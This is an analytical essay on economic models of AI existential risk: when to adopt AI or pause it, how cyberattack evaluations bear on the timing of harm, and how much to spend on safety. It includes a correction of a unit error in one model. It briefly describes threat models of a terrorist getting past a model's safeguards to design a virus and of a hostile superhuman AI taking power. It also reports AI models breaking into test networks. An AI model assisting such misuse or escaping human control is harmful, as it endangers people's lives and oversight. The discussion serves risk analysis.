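Another problem is that Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. In the model, losing a tenth of the population also means losing a tenth of all later generations, so expected welfare falls by the same amount in both cases. In reality, the survivors of a disaster could rebuild and have more children, which is impossible after extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts separate the two risks, and that following those instincts could lower the cutoffs.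 Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason for the instinct, which is that having children protects a family line against one person's death but not against everyone dying at once.

### Waiting for a safer AI

Neither model includes the option of waiting until AI is safer, an omission Jones acknowledges. His cutoffs apply once further delay would no longer reduce the risk. Until then, a risk below the cutoff means only that adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, and adopting it five years later could be better still.

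Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a rule for when to stop delaying AGI. If another year of safety work would raise the chance of surviving AI from 90 to 91 percent, for example, waiting is worth it only when the chance that something else destroys humanity that year is below about 1.1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and warned that people who care mainly about their own survival would have reason to accept even more risk.

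Houlden added pauses to Jones's first model. He assumed 30 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, then tested a six-month pause that lowered the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future.

He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The best pauses included 5 and 13 years, but only when γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for this part, which had stopped at a local optimum instead of searching for the global one. With new code, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

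The case for short pauses also seems stronger than the post implies. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a reduction in yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, Houlden's stated assumptions give a gain of about 0.2 percent from a six-month pause. People with high risk aversion lose little by becoming rich six months later, because they gain little from becoming richer.

In Bostrom's view, waiting does serious harm because people keep dying of other causes. In his models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk from AI is low, and otherwise the best delay is mostly under ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects the fastest progress just after superintelligent systems exist but before anyone deploys them widely, when researchers can test the systems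 themselves. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's models probably overstate how many people would die during a pause of a year or two. They turn 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The constant rate is too high for a short pause because most people's risk of death is low now and rises with age.

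Houlden and Bostrom both have to assume a rate at which safety research would reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that rate as the central unknown. In his scenario, an AI company developing at full speed for 18 months faces a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control, a figure from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. By then its computing power would have grown, so it could develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share and keep using the rest for safety.

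If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both a monthly limit on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and the company's customers lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. The remaining risk is still above Jones's 4.9 percent cutoff for γ = 2 if AI doesn't lengthen lives, though Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control, which might not kill everyone. If research is much less productive, no plan can meet both limits. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

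## Could the harm come before the gains, and how much is worth spending to prevent it?

### One broken link

Chad Jones was at first reassured by simulations in which decades pass before growth visibly accelerates. They seemed to leave 20 or 30 years to sort out jobs, and he assumed that AI able to build a dangerous virus was just as far off. On the podcast that McDowell wrote up, he said he changed his mind because weak links delay the gains from AI but not the harm, since breaking a single link is enough to cause harm. In June 2026 he said he was "probably more worried than I was a year ago". He was also worried by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that already seemed to him to hack computers as well as the best human.

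The first of the two dangers Jones considers is that people misuse AI. For example, a terrorist could get past a model's safeguards and ask it for a virus that is deadlier than Ebola, highly contagious and symptomless for a month. Most such designs might fail, but the terrorist could ask for a hundred. Jones thinks the world has survived the nuclear age so far partly because very few people could launch the weapons, and he doubts it would be as lucky if eight billion people could cause destruction on that scale.

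The second danger is an AI more powerful than humans, which Jones admits sounds more like science fiction. He compares it to learning that an alien spacecraft is passing Pluto. People would be excited at first, then remember that such meetings have usually gone badly for the weaker side. He also raises the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how we can keep power forever over entities more powerful than we are.

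The argument about broken links fits the danger of people misusing AI better than the danger of a hostile AI, but even there it is incomplete, because attackers have weak links too. Somebody who wants to start an epidemic has to design the virus, make it and release it, and failure at any step stops the attack. Jones acknowledges that the virus might require a laboratory. Hacking is different because nearly every step happens on a computer, so an AI that can do all computer work can carry out the whole attack. If Jones is right about the timing, the harm should show up in cybersecurity first. A hostile AI would need people to run power stations and chip factories until robots could do it, which might delay that danger.

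### Attack and defence in 2026

Cybersecurity is also where the evidence is best. In April 2026 an AI model for the first time completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected network without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

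Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test was easier for the attacker because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result supports Jones's claim that AI can break a link long before it can do every job. It does not show that one break-in would do enormous damage, since a bank with good backups could restore the previous day's balances.

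Defenders are improving as well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes officials testing frontier models for cyber defence across the public sector.

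But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Defence is also a weak-links task, because an attacker who can't get through a verified library can look for an unverified one or trick an employee. So for the next few years the evidence supports Jones on cyberattacks. The longer run is harder to predict, because a verified library protects everyone who uses it, while attackers have to break into each target separately.

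### What a 1 percent risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI regardless of the risk and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

Jones starts by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, people in the United States cut back on economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones treats the lost output as money spent on safety. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so spending a similar amount to reduce it might make sense.

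Jones doesn't want to rely too heavily on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and nothing suggests that 4 percent was the right amount. People who stayed at home were also protecting themselves, whereas one person who pays for AI safety barely changes their own risk. And the 0.3 percent died despite the precautions, so that figure doesn't measure how many deaths the 4 percent prevented.

His second calculation is more useful. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, which was about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. This is the most that society should pay to eliminate the risk. How much it should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

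### The spending model

In the model, society spends a share s of GDP on safety until the risk arrives, and people consume the rest. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of a person's remaining life is measured in years of consumption. It is about 180 years, which is $10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000.

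The condition implies that society should raise safety spending until the cost of a little more equals the benefit. If spending rises by 1 percent, people give up s/(1 − s) percent of their consumption. The risk falls slightly, and that reduction is worth the same fraction of the value of a life.

Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. With an effectiveness of 0.01, spending 1 percent more would reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1 percent × 180 = 1.8 percent, so s is also about 1.8 percent of GDP.

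In the full model, the effectiveness of spending is no longer fixed, and each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction from AI after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. The baseline also sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

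| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
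| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline result is far above 1.8 percent mainly because effectiveness at that point on the curve is 0.275, about 27 times the first guess. In the last row, Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population. Its members have their whole lives ahead of them, so he values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the total value at stake.

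He then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best share of GDP to spend is 8.1 percent. It rises to 18.4 percent if one future generation counts, and to 20.7 percent if the risk can be as high as 10 percent. In a third of the main runs, it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending nothing would be best at an initial risk of 0.1 percent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, and he keeps that conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter.

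### A problem with the units

The large spending percentages in the March 2025 draft don't fit its estimate of what safety is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP. But the draft values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP, so society would pay more than twice what it could gain.

The cause appears to be a mix-up of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years' spending as if it were one year's. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 percent figure would be correct for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the 8.3 percent figure for a 5 percent risk.

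At the baseline risk of 1 percent, even the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where the best share falls from 29.5 percent to 2.7 percent. Spending nothing would also be best in most of the random runs. The first estimate of 1.8 percent shrinks to about 0.18 percent if the spending has to continue for ten years.

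The $100,000 figure still holds, because Jones does spread that sum over the years. But his claim that large spending is justified even if future people are given no weight holds only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than in his baseline. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4 percent.

### How large is the risk, and how much of it can money remove?

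Many AI researchers would put the risk above 2.4 percent. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed more than 2,500 people with publications in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 percent. If those medians applied to the next ten years, optimal spending in the corrected model would be 8.3 or 15.8 percent of GDP.

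These survey estimates are weak support for such sums, though. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the question in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, where the median was also 5 percent, covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. They add that the answers in a still earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

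Even less is known about how much risk money can remove. In his random runs, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk, which is close to admitting that nobody knows. How quickly the returns to spending diminish also matters. In the model, the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth billion. But if some precautions are cheap and very effective, a modest budget could be well worth it even where spending a tenth of GDP would be a waste.

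Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this difficulty by asking whether particular government programmes pass a cost-benefit test. They estimate that Americans have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident. On the same assumptions, the risk from AI alone is a little under 0.6 percent. They argue that many available programmes are worth their cost to people alive today. A low average return on safety spending wouldn't refute this argument, since governments can choose the best programmes first.

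Their reason for leaving future generations out is political. They argue that anyone who considers it an overwhelming loss if those generations never exist should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would refuse. Governments already use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't call for such sacrifices. Jones also wants a case for spending that doesn't depend on future people, but his corrected baseline supports spending 2.7 percent of GDP if they are counted and nothing if they are not.

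### Who should pay?

In slides from May 2026, Jones calls it "easy to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP on safety, or $100 billion a year. This is much less than the model's 15.8 percent, and easier to defend. It would cost each American about $3,000 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. On Jones's baseline curve, it would reduce the risk by only about 0.01 points, so safety spending would have to be nearly three times as effective as he assumes. That condition is far easier to meet than the one for spending a tenth of GDP, and the calculation counts only American lives.

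Jones also asks whether society is "massively underinvesting" in safety. But his slides don't include a figure for what companies and governments spend now, so readers can't tell from them how far that spending falls short of $100 billion.

Jones has good reason to expect too little spending on safety, because AI companies don't bear the full risk they create. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death for every American is worth about $34 trillion. A company that considers only its owners and staff will ignore nearly all of that value, and one that slows down to be careful may lose to a competitor.

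Jones therefore asks whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and use the revenue to subsidise safety, but he does not propose a rate. US spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025, according to a paper summarised in *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026). Raising $100 billion from that would have taken a tax of about 46 percent, even if the tax had not reduced spending. A lower rate might raise the same amount now, since spending more than doubled in 2025.

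The tax would also slow AI development, which is a loss in Jones's models unless the delay makes AI safer. Data centres could move to countries without the tax. In a May 2026 speech that Clark also summarises, Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, argued that no country can protect itself from existential risks alone. If so, each country has a reason to leave the spending to others.
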